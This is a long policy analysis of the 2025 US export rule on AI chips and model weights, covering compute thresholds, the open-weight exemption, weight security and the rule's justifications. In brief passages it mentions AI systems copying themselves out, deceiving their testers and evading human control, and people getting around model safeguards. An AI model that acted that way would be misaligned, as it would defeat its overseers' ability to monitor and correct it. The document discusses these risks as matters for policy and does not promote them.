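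The rule did not control published weights. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open release. Small research groups could study the safety of open models and develop defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build some of the leading translation applications. BIS cited a July 2024 report on open models by the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, and said the government would keep monitoring the risks and might act if they grew.

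Published models also affected the treatment of closed ones. If anyone can download a model of a certain ability, a hostile state gains little by stealing a closed model that is no better. BIS therefore let the threshold rise with the best published model:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and N

N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. An example with invented numbers shows how this would have worked. Suppose a company publishes a model, P, that scores 70 on the aggregate, and officials conclude that a developer needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach that score. The threshold then triples, with these results for three closed models:

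| Closed model | Training operations | Score | License needed before P | License needed after P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10²⁶ | 75 | Yes | No |
| B | 4 × 10²⁶ | 68 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 6 × 10²⁶ | 85 | Yes | Yes |

Model C is well ahead of anything published and stays under control, as BIS intended. BIS explained the provision as an exemption for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", which would free B and keep A under control. But the regulation compared operations, so it does the reverse. A is better than P but becomes free to export, because its developer used efficient methods and needed few operations. B stays under control although anyone can download a better model. Cases like A were quite likely, since BIS itself observed that closed developers had private methods for getting more ability out of the same computing power.

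N can also fall. If better methods later cut the operations needed for a score of 70 to 1.5 × 10²⁶, the threshold, read literally, drops to that number. Model A then needs a license again, although it has not changed and P is still free to download.

Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it. They could rely on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Building a fair aggregate of benchmarks takes some work, because developers do not all use the same tests and models soon reach top scores on most of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later presented a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on a single scale, even when two models share no tests.

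### Fine-tuning, remote use and rented computers

A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private has a new closed model. Without an exemption, it might have needed a license for a model that was already mostly public. BIS exempted such models if the additional training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of N, whichever was higher. In the example above, 25 percent of N is 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a very large amount of additional training.

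Closed models had no such allowance for fine-tuning. A closed model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations was not controlled, but fine-tuning it with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have brought the total above 10²⁶ and made the model subject to the controls. The same fine-tuning of a published model trained with the same number of operations would have needed no license.

Most customers use closed models remotely through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. BIS placed no new restrictions on this access. It wanted people around the world to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. A developer who serves a model through an API can keep its safeguards on, which are much easier to remove for someone who holds the weights. The conditions for validated end users, the approved data center companies, also allowed API access,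 and BIS could withdraw that permission only if it imposed equivalent limits on computers in the United States.

A foreign customer can also rent chips from a cloud company, train a model on them and take the weights home. BIS added a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter should look into, for cloud companies that help a customer from outside the first tier train a covered model. BIS warned that the weights were likely to leave the country and that the cloud company might then have aided a violation. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

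The red flag was much milder than the conditions on chips abroad, whose owners generally could not rent them out for such training. An Indian company could still have rented a cluster in Virginia and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It could then have left the weights in Virginia and served customers in India through an API. Sending the weights to Mumbai would have required a license that BIS was likely to refuse. The company could also have published the weights and then sent them anywhere without a license.

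### Security for stored weights

A company that used the exception to store covered weights abroad had to meet the same three groups of security requirements as validated end users. These covered the physical protection of data centers and the risk of weights leaking through a network or through staff.

The company had to keep covered weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, and to log how people used its systems. It had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, and determine the rate at which each one needed to send out data to work. It then had to monitor the outgoing data and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API that it had secured against extraction.

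The six-month test was strict. Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit works out as

10¹² ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

This is about half a megabit per second, slower than most home internet connections. Almost any ordinary network link to the machines holding the weights would have exceeded it, and staff as well as customers would have had to work through restricted channels.

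The personnel rules were based on work history. People who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a third-tier country could not have unescorted access to the data center, and former employees of companies from those countries needed additional vetting. The company also had to run a program to detect insider threats, and an accredited outside auditor had to confirm every year that the data centers met the government's cybersecurity standard.

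These requirements had a large gap because they applied only to companies that used the export exception or had validated status. An American developer that kept its weights in the United States and sought neither did not have to meet them. A developer's own network in California is at least as attractive to thieves as a copy of the weights in Zurich, but ECCN 4E091 did nothing to protect that network.

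### How much the control would have added

The controls on weights and chips depended on each other. The best argument for controlling weights is that their theft would undo much of the effect of the chip controls, by giving China the product of thousands of chips that those controls were meant to keep from it. In BIS's view, a rival who obtained a model's architecture and code would still need the weights, and could not train its own without the chips.

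The argument about theft overstates the rule's benefit, because a license requirement works only on companies that transfer weights openly. By BIS's own assessment, developers already kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves. The rule could reduce theft only indirectly, by limiting the number of copies abroad and requiring better protection for them. This would have had some value as American companies placed more of their models in foreign data centers, but it depended more on the security requirements than on the presumption of denial.

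### Training compute in 2026

In 2025, the number of models above the common compute thresholds seemed likely to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. It also examined the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the 2025 rule.

Evidence from December 2026 points to a different problem with ECCN 4E091, which would not have covered most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, is mainly about how AI companies might agree to limit the pace of development, but it also includes data on the training of Anthropic's models, which developers rarely share. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training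 with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, too few for the control to apply.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that several models that had advanced the frontier were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, some with much less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models.

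Anthropic's figures allow for exceptions. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures include the training that follows the main run, and concluded that they were bad news for international agreements based on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models did not mean all, and that Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, might well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the control might still have applied to a few of the most capable models, which were the ones BIS cared about most.

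Even so, a fixed threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and less than 3 × 10²⁴ after two years. Developers could build increasingly capable models without reaching the threshold.

Training methods have also changed. When European lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, the main training run accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely more on additional training in reasoning, on data generated by other models, and on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. BIS's count included later training, so it would have covered the reasoning stage.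 But it excluded data preparation, so the other two methods could have been a loophole. A developer might have used 10²⁷ operations to train a large model for internal use, had it write training material, and then trained a small model on that material with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the writing counted as preparing data, the developer could have exported the small model freely.

By 2026, Chinese developers had released the best open-weight models, which were some months behind the leading closed ones. Whether these releases would have raised the moving threshold depends on whose methods officials had in mind when they asked how many operations a model "needed". By the methods of January 2025, a developer would probably have needed far more than 10²⁶ operations to match the Chinese models, so N would have risen and more American closed models would have become free to export. But Anthropic had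 reached the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so by its methods N might have been lower than that, in which case the threshold would not have moved. Under BIS's own reading of the provision, the Chinese releases would have freed every weaker closed model from the controls.

Critics had objected to the threshold from the start for a different reason. Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, told BIS in a public comment that larger models were not necessarily more harmful. The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether he was right, but it shows that a model can be highly capable without an enormous training run, which is the more serious problem for a rule that used training compute to identify dangerous models.

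A lower threshold would only partly solve the problem. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers, which McCandlish expects would affect his own company more than most. As a threshold for export controls, 10²⁵ would have covered many of the models that BIS left out because comparable ones were available abroad. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its main training run. It does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so it misses some of the same progress. When BIS next restricted models, in June 2026, it named two Anthropic models instead of using a threshold.

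### The advantage for open release

Because the rule exempted published weights, a developer could post a covered model's weights online for everyone, including the Chinese armed forces, without a license. The same developer could expect a refusal if it applied to send one copy to a well-guarded server at a Swiss bank. *The open weight paradox* criticizes ECCN 4E091 on these grounds, saying it was meant to control weights but exempted most of them. The essay adds that the gap is hard to close because nobody can recall weights after publication, and a ban on publishing might be unconstitutional, since American courts have long protected computer code as speech.

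The exemption probably gave companies little incentive to publish their models' weights. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a closed model would give up most of its advantage by publishing the weights, and few would do that to avoid a license application. The greater danger was that a developer with other reasons to publish would release a model as capable as the ones BIS was controlling. In January 2025 BIS could reasonably consider this unlikely, since the best open models were behind the best closed ones and none was known to have been trained with 10²⁶ operations. The case for the exemption weakened as open models improved.

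The Trump administration made the same choice in the framework it completed in August 2026 for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. The framework apparently does not cover open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the same month that officials had told AI companies they were considering including them.

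## Which risks the 2025 rule addressed: its stated reasons compared with its provisions

In its explanatory preamble to the 2025 rule, BIS justified the new limits mainly by the danger of deliberate harm. That danger explains many of the provisions well, but it does not easily explain the ceiling on chips for Switzerland or the requirement that an American cloud company with universal status keep half of its computing power in the United States.

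### The reasons in the preamble

BIS wrote that better AI models would help "malicious actors" threaten national security. It took its list of dangers from the US intelligence community's February 2024 threat assessment: stronger military and intelligence systems, weapons of mass destruction that non-experts could develop, powerful cyberattacks, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. Its most detailed example was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model might supply procedures and help with troubleshooting, letting untrained people design and produce a weapon cheaply.

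The preamble groups very different actors, such as armies and terrorist groups, under one heading. An army that wants better radar, jamming or planning has its own engineers and needs chips. A terrorist group is more likely to need a finished model, so controls on model weights matter more against it than limits on chips. BIS based its 2022 controls on the danger from armies and intelligence services, and concluded that even small numbers of chips would help them. The 2025 rule added limits on quantities of chips large enough to train a frontier model, whoever the buyer was.

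BIS mentioned accidents only once, when it quoted the warning in President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. It did not develop the point. Elsewhere, it came closest to the subject when it listed the benefits of letting advanced AI spread in stages. It wrote that the delay would give time to understand the risks of each generation of models and to develop "safety mitigations" before the best weights and largest clusters spread around the world.

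The preamble also describes AI's benefits at some length, including better climate models and better access to healthcare and education. BIS expected foreign companies to discover uses that American ones would miss, and concluded that the world could not have the full benefits unless vetted companies abroad could get large numbers of chips.

The rule's last major reason was American leadership, which the 2018 export control law treats as part of national security. In the preamble, BIS used this reason mainly to justify permissions rather than restrictions on other countries. It reasoned that to stay ahead, American developers might have to build large clusters abroad and store their models there to serve foreign customers.

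### What officials said in public

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes officials defending the restrictions. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the government had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership", and that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of keeping the technology from foreign adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Matthew Borman, a senior export control official, mentioned weapons systems and other military uses. Nobody quoted in the release mentioned AI systems that might malfunction or escape control.

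A White House fact sheet from the same day, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), included economic aims alongside the warnings about weapons and surveillance. It called for the world's AI to run "on American rails" and presented universal validated status as a way to spread American technology "while keeping frontier training at home". The Trump administration later made the first aim its main reason for promoting exports, so that part of its policy was less of a change than it seemed.

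A senior official also estimated that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's and said that "every minute counts", according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025).

BIS controlled both chips and model weights for "regional stability", which eCFR's *Regional stability* describes as a foreign policy purpose. The label is weaker evidence of BIS's reasons than it appears, since choosing it also had a technical effect. BIS pointed out that an existing license exception no longer covered some of the chips, because it now controlled them for reasons other than national security.

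### The provisions and the framings they fit

The table sorts the main provisions by the framing that best explains them. The last column gives other purposes they could have served.

| Provision | Best fit | Other possible purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of denial for China and other third-tier countries | Misuse | Slowing a rival |
| Checks on customers and on how they use the chips | Misuse | Few |
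| License requirement and security standards for closed weights | Misuse | Stopping an AI system from copying itself out |
| Twice-yearly reports of installed chips | Misuse | Oversight of large training runs |
| Ban on training the largest closed models outside the first tier | Structural | Protection against theft, easier oversight |
| Country allocations and ceilings for national validated end users | Structural | Limiting diversion |
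| Minimum share of computing power in the United States | Structural | Building up domestic industry |
| Exemption for published weights | None clearly | Research, small companies, wider access |

A provision is "structural" here if it dealt with the distribution of AI power between states, whether or not it made that distribution safer.

### Measures against misuse

The rule's clearest measures against misuse governed how chips were used after they were sold. Validated end users had to ensure that nobody used their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. They also had to keep the armed forces and intelligence services of third-tier countries from using the chips. Applicants needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so. A government worried only about accidents or an arms race would have had little reason to set these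 conditions.

BIS was less thorough about the risk from terrorists and criminals. It left API access unrestricted and observed that developers typically build in safeguards against requests for help with weapons. But the rule did not require developers to have such safeguards or show that they worked. A group that could get around a closed model's safeguards could have used it for help with weapons without obtaining the weights.

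An essay in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, objects more broadly that people can already misuse existing models and will be able to do more with later ones, whether or not the rest of the world stays slightly behind the United States. This is a good argument against the country ceilings as a defense against misuse, since a terrorist group does not need 50,000 chips to misuse a model. It is weaker against the control on model weights, which BIS aimed at the next generation of models rather than existing ones.

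### Accidents and the duty to report tests

Some provisions could have helped to prevent accidents. If companies had trained the largest models in only about twenty countries, governments would have had fewer places to supervise. Reports of installed chips would have shown where such training was possible. But the reports covered the number and type of chips in each facility, so BIS would not have learned from them what a company was training or how the model behaved.

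Ball distinguishes the potential for misuse from the fact that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. The safeguards he suggests for frontier developers include work on keeping models under control, public information about evaluations, and government testing before release. The 2025 rule required none of these. It did require validated end users to follow a National Security Agency guide to deploying AI securely, but as part of its cybersecurity standards. It gave the US AI Safety Institute a role in judging whether a closed model was more capable than the best published one, but not whether either was safe.

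The rule also did not require reports of AI accidents. Validated end users had 30 days to report chips that were stolen, lost or tampered with in transit, but the rule did not require developers to tell anyone if a model deceived the people testing it.

Executive Order 14110 came much closer to what the accident framing calls for. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that the order required developers of certain powerful models to carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and to report to the government. The reports had to cover how developers trained the models, who held the weights and what the tests found. The order also set requirements for large computing clusters. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry.

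Even this duty came from fear of misuse as well as accidents. Covington notes that it applied only to models that posed a "serious risk" to security and related interests and met certain technical conditions, so it did not cover most AI systems. The order's examples of serious risks included models that could help with weapons and cyberattacks and models that could evade human control through deception.

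President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, one week after the 2025 rule took effect. His administration called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The government issued a new order in June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares with the old one. Some of the tasks are similar, but oversight of models is voluntary under the new order. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out using the testing framework as authority for mandatory licensing.

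While the reporting duty was in force, the 2025 rule's drafters could assume that another part of the government would learn about dangerous behavior in American models. After the revocation, the rule could still have delayed the spread of advanced AI, but the government no longer required developers to report what they learned during the delay.

### The distribution of computing power

BIS gave diversion as one reason for the ceilings on second-tier countries. It said that any export of advanced models, or of the means to produce them, increased the risk of theft, even if the export went to an ally with strong controls of its own. A ceiling limits how much a country can lose or pass on. A government might also seize a data center on its territory, and BIS required validated end users to have procedures to guard against this.

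The ceilings suggest that BIS also wanted to limit what a country could achieve with its chips, however well it guarded them. If diversion had been the main concern, Switzerland would have received a higher allocation than Yemen, but they received the same one. BIS kept the ceilings for national validated end users about a year behind the frontier, and it expected the country allocations to let second-tier countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

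The ban on training supports the same conclusion. A national validated end user in India had to meet largely the same security standards as an American cloud company, but it would have needed permission from BIS to train a closed model above the threshold there. It could have fine-tuned one, using up to 25 percent of the operations in the original training. A universal validated end user faced the same ban on training in India, so the restriction depended on the location as well as the owner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* notes that the limits on location kept the largest data centers in the places Washington trusted most.

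The minimum American share makes sense if the aim was to keep a large part of the world's AI capacity on American soil. Trust does not explain it, because BIS trusted Japan enough to let Japanese companies install any number of chips without a license. Moving an American company's chips from Virginia to Tokyo was therefore unlikely to be a serious diversion risk. French and Japanese companies with universal status did not have to keep half of their chips at home or in the United States.

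The requirement that a company keep half its computing power at home was fairly weak, since it applied only to companies that wanted universal status. An American company without this status could have put most of its chips in Japan under the exception for partners. In effect, the requirement was one of the conditions for easier access to the second tier.

These provisions addressed the balance of power between states but did little about structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe it, because reducing that risk requires restraint from every side. The 2025 rule restricted where American companies could put some of their chips, but not how many they could own or how fast they could develop new models.

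### Denying chips to China

The presumption of denial for China is the hardest part of the rule to classify, because each of the three explanations below accounts for it.

The rule's treatment of China could be explained by concern about misuse, if a hostile state is seen as a very capable malicious actor. BIS had identified military planning, electronic warfare and mass surveillance as likely uses of the chips, and the White House said that countries of concern were already using AI, including American-made AI, for such harmful purposes. The treatment of small orders supports this explanation. A Brazilian company could buy 1,699 H100s a year without a license, while a Chinese company could expect to be refused even one. So few chips would not affect the balance of power, but BIS believed they could help an army. The White House also said the rule would still allow general-purpose uses in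 China, from telecommunications to banking, which fits a policy aimed at particular harms.

The structural explanation does not depend on China's intentions. If two rivals are nearly equal in a technology that could decide a war, each has reason to fear falling behind, and a crisis becomes more dangerous even if neither wants to attack. A clear and stable lead might remove that pressure by making a race pointless. The ceilings on friendly countries give this explanation some support, since BIS limited the capacity of states it did not accuse of anything. But a government trying to stabilize a rivalry would normally offer the rival something in return for restraint, and BIS neither set terms on which China could earn more chips nor proposed a mutual limit.

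The third explanation is that the United States wanted to win, which was reason enough for the rule without a specific harm to prevent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, interpreted the rule as an attempt to formalize the use of AI exports as leverage for geopolitical and technological concessions. CSIS called it an exercise in "technological statecraft". The White House's description of the agreements it offered other governments supports both interpretations. To have its ceiling doubled, a country had to align with the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy, and clean energy has no obvious connection to bioweapons or the Chinese army. The requirement that validated end users stop depending on Chinese AI chips and networking equipment would also have taken customers from Chinese suppliers, though BIS could defend it as protection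 against espionage.

The competition was over national power, however, and markets were one means of pursuing it. Ordinary commercial competition explains the rule poorly. Axios counted Nvidia, Oracle and industry groups among the losers, and a government that only wanted to sell more American chips would not have limited sales to India.

Even in this broader form, the aim of leadership does not settle what a government should do. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) cited the national security benefits of US leadership in AI when it agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, about a third above the H100's. The same aim had accompanied a near-total refusal of such sales a year earlier. Anyone who justifies a policy by leadership must also explain whether selling chips to a rival strengthens the seller or the buyer more.

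The three explanations differ most in what would end the controls. If the problem is misuse, the controls could end when China changes how it uses AI, or when inspectors can check how it does. If the problem is structural, they could end with an agreement that both sides can verify. If the aim is to stay ahead in a competition for power, they have no natural end. The 2025 rule set no condition for ending the controls and no limits on American developers, and together these omissions count against the structural explanation. Misuse best explains the ban on even small sales, and competition for power best explains the effort to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries.

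### Concentration, racing and the value of a lead

The rule may have made the structural risks of AI worse. The essay in The Diplomat argues that it would have created a two-tier world order, with the United States and its close allies keeping a lasting lead in a technology that was coming to determine economic and military strength. Countries competing for dominance would not cooperate on the dangers of AI, including misuse.

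The essay predicts that the excluded countries would turn to China as Chinese chips improved. Shortly before the rule appeared, China had announced a plan to help developing countries build AI capacity. In early 2025 few governments could realistically accept, because Chinese chips were worse and scarce, and because open cooperation with China might lose them access to American chips. Better Chinese chips would make the offer a way to avoid the second tier's limits. The United States would then face a stronger competitor with more customers, and would have less influence over how China or those customers used AI.

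The essay overstates how completely the rule shut second-tier companies out of frontier AI development. Such a company could still have rented a cluster in the United States from a cloud company that lacked validated status. The training ban also covered only closed models, so a company that planned to publish its model's weights might have escaped it. But the first route depended on an American supplier, and the second required giving the model away. The objection to concentration still holds, and it applies to companies as well as countries, because the percentage limits let the largest cloud companies place the most computing capacity abroad.

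The reply to the objection about racing is that a longer lead gives developers more time to test their models. A developer with a secure lead can spend three months testing a model, while one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would fall behind them. On the senior official's estimate of the American lead, three months would use up half of it if it was 6 months, and only a sixth if it was 18. Controls that lengthen the lead therefore make it easier to be cautious, and BIS's hope that safety mitigations would be in place before advanced AI spread rests on this reasoning. A lead may also be hard to recover once lost. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that supported the rule's core aims, warned that even short pauses in the controls could result in large-scale stockpiling and smuggling of chips.

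This reply works only if the lead depends on chips. The Diplomat cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a model comparable to the best ones within days of the rule's announcement. DeepSeek had trained it on just over 2,000 chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with American limits. This suggests that a country can be much further ahead in chips than in models. It doesn't show that computing power no longer matters, since a developer with the same methods and more chips could go further.

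The reply is weakest on whether anyone would use the lead for safety. The leading American developers were competing with one another as well as with China, and a lead of 18 months over a company in Hangzhou gives a company in San Francisco little time if its closest rival is nearby. To turn the national lead into time for safety, these developers would all have had to slow down together, either by agreement or because the government made them. The 2025 rule provided for neither, and Executive Order 14110 had required only tests and reports. The official who said that every minute counted was arguing against any delay in the controls, and officials generally spoke of the lead as something to protect and extend.

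### Where BIS had to choose

Where different reasons for controlling chips supported the same measure, BIS could include it in the rule without deciding which danger was greatest. Securing model weights was one such measure. Another was recording the locations of large clusters, which would help investigators looking for smuggled chips, safety regulators, or inspectors under a possible later treaty.

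BIS chose to allow the publication of model weights, at least for the time being, even though it feared what a terrorist group could do with one stolen copy of a model and publication gives everyone a copy. Someone worried mainly about misuse would at least have wanted a review before release, while someone worried about power concentrating in a few companies would have wanted more publication.

BIS made the opposite choice for well-guarded companies in the second tier, keeping them about a generation behind the frontier even after they had passed the security checks. Passing those checks made the case for limiting them on grounds of misuse much weaker, and a concern about concentration would have favored letting them grow.

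BIS's most important choice was to require so little of American developers. It has no general power over how they train models at home, but universal validated status gave it a strong bargaining position. The big American cloud companies wanted this status, some of them also developed frontier models, and several of its conditions applied to the whole company, including parents and subsidiaries. BIS used that position to regulate guards, windows, investors and the location of chips, and could also have added a duty to test models and report accidents. Instead, it promised to attach no conditions beyond those on its list when it approved an application for universal status, and the list contained no such duty.

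## January to May 2025: objections, defenses and the decision not to enforce

BIS accepted comments on the 2025 rule until May 15, the day companies were due to start complying with most of it. The Trump administration took office on January 20, so it had about four months to decide what to do with the rule it had inherited. In February, CSIS thought the administration would probably keep the rule and expand it, because the ceilings gave the president something to bargain with. Chip makers, cloud companies and several allied governments were already asking him to drop the rule.

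### Lost sales

Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than in the United States, according to Fortune (2025), and had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle. Its vice president Ned Finkle complained in the company's January statement that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. He predicted that the rule would weaken American companies without improving security, since it would control technology already found in gaming computers. The claim about gaming computers was mostly wrong, because an existing exception let powerful gaming chips go anywhere outside the third tier.

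Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck attacked the plan in a series of blog posts. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) called it a worse idea than the Clipper Chip, a failed 1990s scheme for encryption that the government could unlock. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) claimed that the draft would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. That figure is not credible as a share of business, because the United States and its 18 partners already had more than three quarters of the world's AI data center capacity, and companies there could keep buying chips.

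Glueck's criticism of the final text, in *America Last?* (2025), was better. He pointed out that the percentage limits counted every controlled chip a company owned, whatever its use. A cloud company that installed more chips for video games in Texas could therefore place more in Malaysia, although the risk in Malaysia had not changed. Glueck argued that if a certain number of chips in a country is dangerous, it is dangerous regardless of how many the owner has at home. This is a strong objection to the limits as a defense against misuse, but a weaker one if BIS wanted to keep most of the world's AI capacity in the United States and allied countries, which is what a limit on shares does.

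Glueck also divided the 25 percent that a company could place in the whole second tier by the 7 percent it could place in one country, and concluded that 143 countries had in effect been reduced to three and a half. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) similarly predicted that each cloud company would pick the three most promising markets and neglect the rest. The rule did not require this, since a company could have put half a percent in each of fifty countries. But a few large data centers are cheaper to run than many small ones, so some concentration was likely.

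Brookings was more concerned about what lost sales would do at home. It argued that foreign sales fund the American research and investment that produce the next generation of chips, so restricting those sales weakens the whole cycle. It also expected the approved cloud companies to grow close to their regulators and use that position against newcomers. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) also raised regulatory capture, with "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in its headline.

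The best reply to the argument about sales was that chips were scarce. Anthropic, an AI developer, wrote in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS on April 29, that there were too few chips and too little electrical equipment to build data centers at full pace both in the United States and abroad. If so, a ceiling on chip sales to Malaysia would have cost Nvidia little in 2025, because other customers would have bought the chips. Nvidia would have lost sales later, once supply caught up with demand.

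Anthropic also argued that without the rule, cheap energy and subsidies abroad would draw data centers out of the United States, and that within three to five years Americans might depend on foreign computing power. It compared this to solar panels and batteries, which American companies developed and Chinese companies now dominate. The comparison is loose, since American companies would have owned many of the foreign data centers. Microsoft also planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than half of it in the United States, which did not suggest that data centers were leaving the country.

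Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia wanted as many buyers as possible, while Anthropic needed large amounts of computing power and stood to gain if more of it stayed in the United States.

The day after the White House announced the rule, the research institute RAND published a more detached account by the AI researcher Lennart Heim, who had worked on the survey by Sastry and colleagues. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) described computing power as a means of shaping how AI spreads. In his analysis, the government was trying at once to keep its lead, manage security risks and spread the benefits of AI, and the rule put computing providers from the first tier in a leading position.

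On this view, American companies would not necessarily lose the second tier. A bank in Mumbai that could not get its own chips would rent them from an American cloud company. CSIS thought such customers would find it hard to leave later, because they would have to move their data, retrain their staff and rebuild their software. The dispute was therefore about whether a restricted buyer would rent from an American company or look for another supplier.

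### Whether Huawei could have filled the gap

The critics were sure that buyers would turn to other suppliers, and most critics named China. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* calls the rule a "gift" to the Chinese AI industry and cites how quickly Chinese companies had expanded in 5G telephone networks. In March the trade group TechNet warned the new commerce secretary in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that China and other restricted countries could turn to producers outside the United States.

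In 2025, however, Huawei had neither competitive chips nor spare capacity. CSIS put Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. It also cited a projection that Huawei would make 1.8 million 910B and 910C chips by the end of the year, while American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone, most of them much faster than Huawei's.

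Huawei's output was still large compared with the rule's ceilings. Anthropic listed the newer 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 12,480, or about four fifths of an H100. If all 1.8 million chips had been 910Cs, they would have equaled about 1.4 million H100s, enough to fill 28 country allocations.

But Chinese companies needed those chips themselves. By Anthropic's figures, they received about a million of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips in 2024 and ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, before the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. Companies buying so many of these weaker chips were unlikely to leave much of Huawei's production for customers in Brazil or India. Anthropic added that only about a fifth of the 910B chips produced were free of defects, a share that had not improved in years.

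Glueck argued that a buyer could make up for weaker chips by installing more of them, though he had no answer to the shortage. He also argued that the demand American companies could not meet would pay for Chinese factories that Beijing would otherwise have to subsidize. Anthropic accepted that Huawei's complete systems roughly matched Nvidia's in raw computing power, but objected that they used far more electricity, since a 910C does half as much arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's GB200. The extra electricity use would matter less in the Gulf states, which have plenty of energy, than almost anywhere else.

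The gap had not closed by the end of 2025. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire disputed a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, and in December an analyst told Semafor that Huawei's chips were "lousy" because of export controls. So the critics were wrong if they meant that Huawei was ready to take over the second-tier market in 2025. Whether the ceilings would have helped it do so by 2028 is unknown, because second-tier buyers were never subject to them.

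### Three readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model came out within days of the rule, and almost everyone in the debate cited it. Glueck thought it showed that customers who were denied American technology would have a decent alternative in a Chinese model running in a Chinese cloud. He did not think the United States had lost its lead, and called DeepSeek's methods "far more evolutionary than revolutionary."

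Anthropic drew the opposite lesson in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), where one heading reads "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work". DeepSeek had assembled a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. He estimated that Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as American ones to get the same result, and up to four times as much after including their less efficient use of data.

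CSIS thought the shortage of chips had made DeepSeek more inventive, and that developers in second-tier countries might respond to the ceilings the same way. They could build on free Chinese models and need little American hardware. China would then gain influence through software even if it had no chips to sell.

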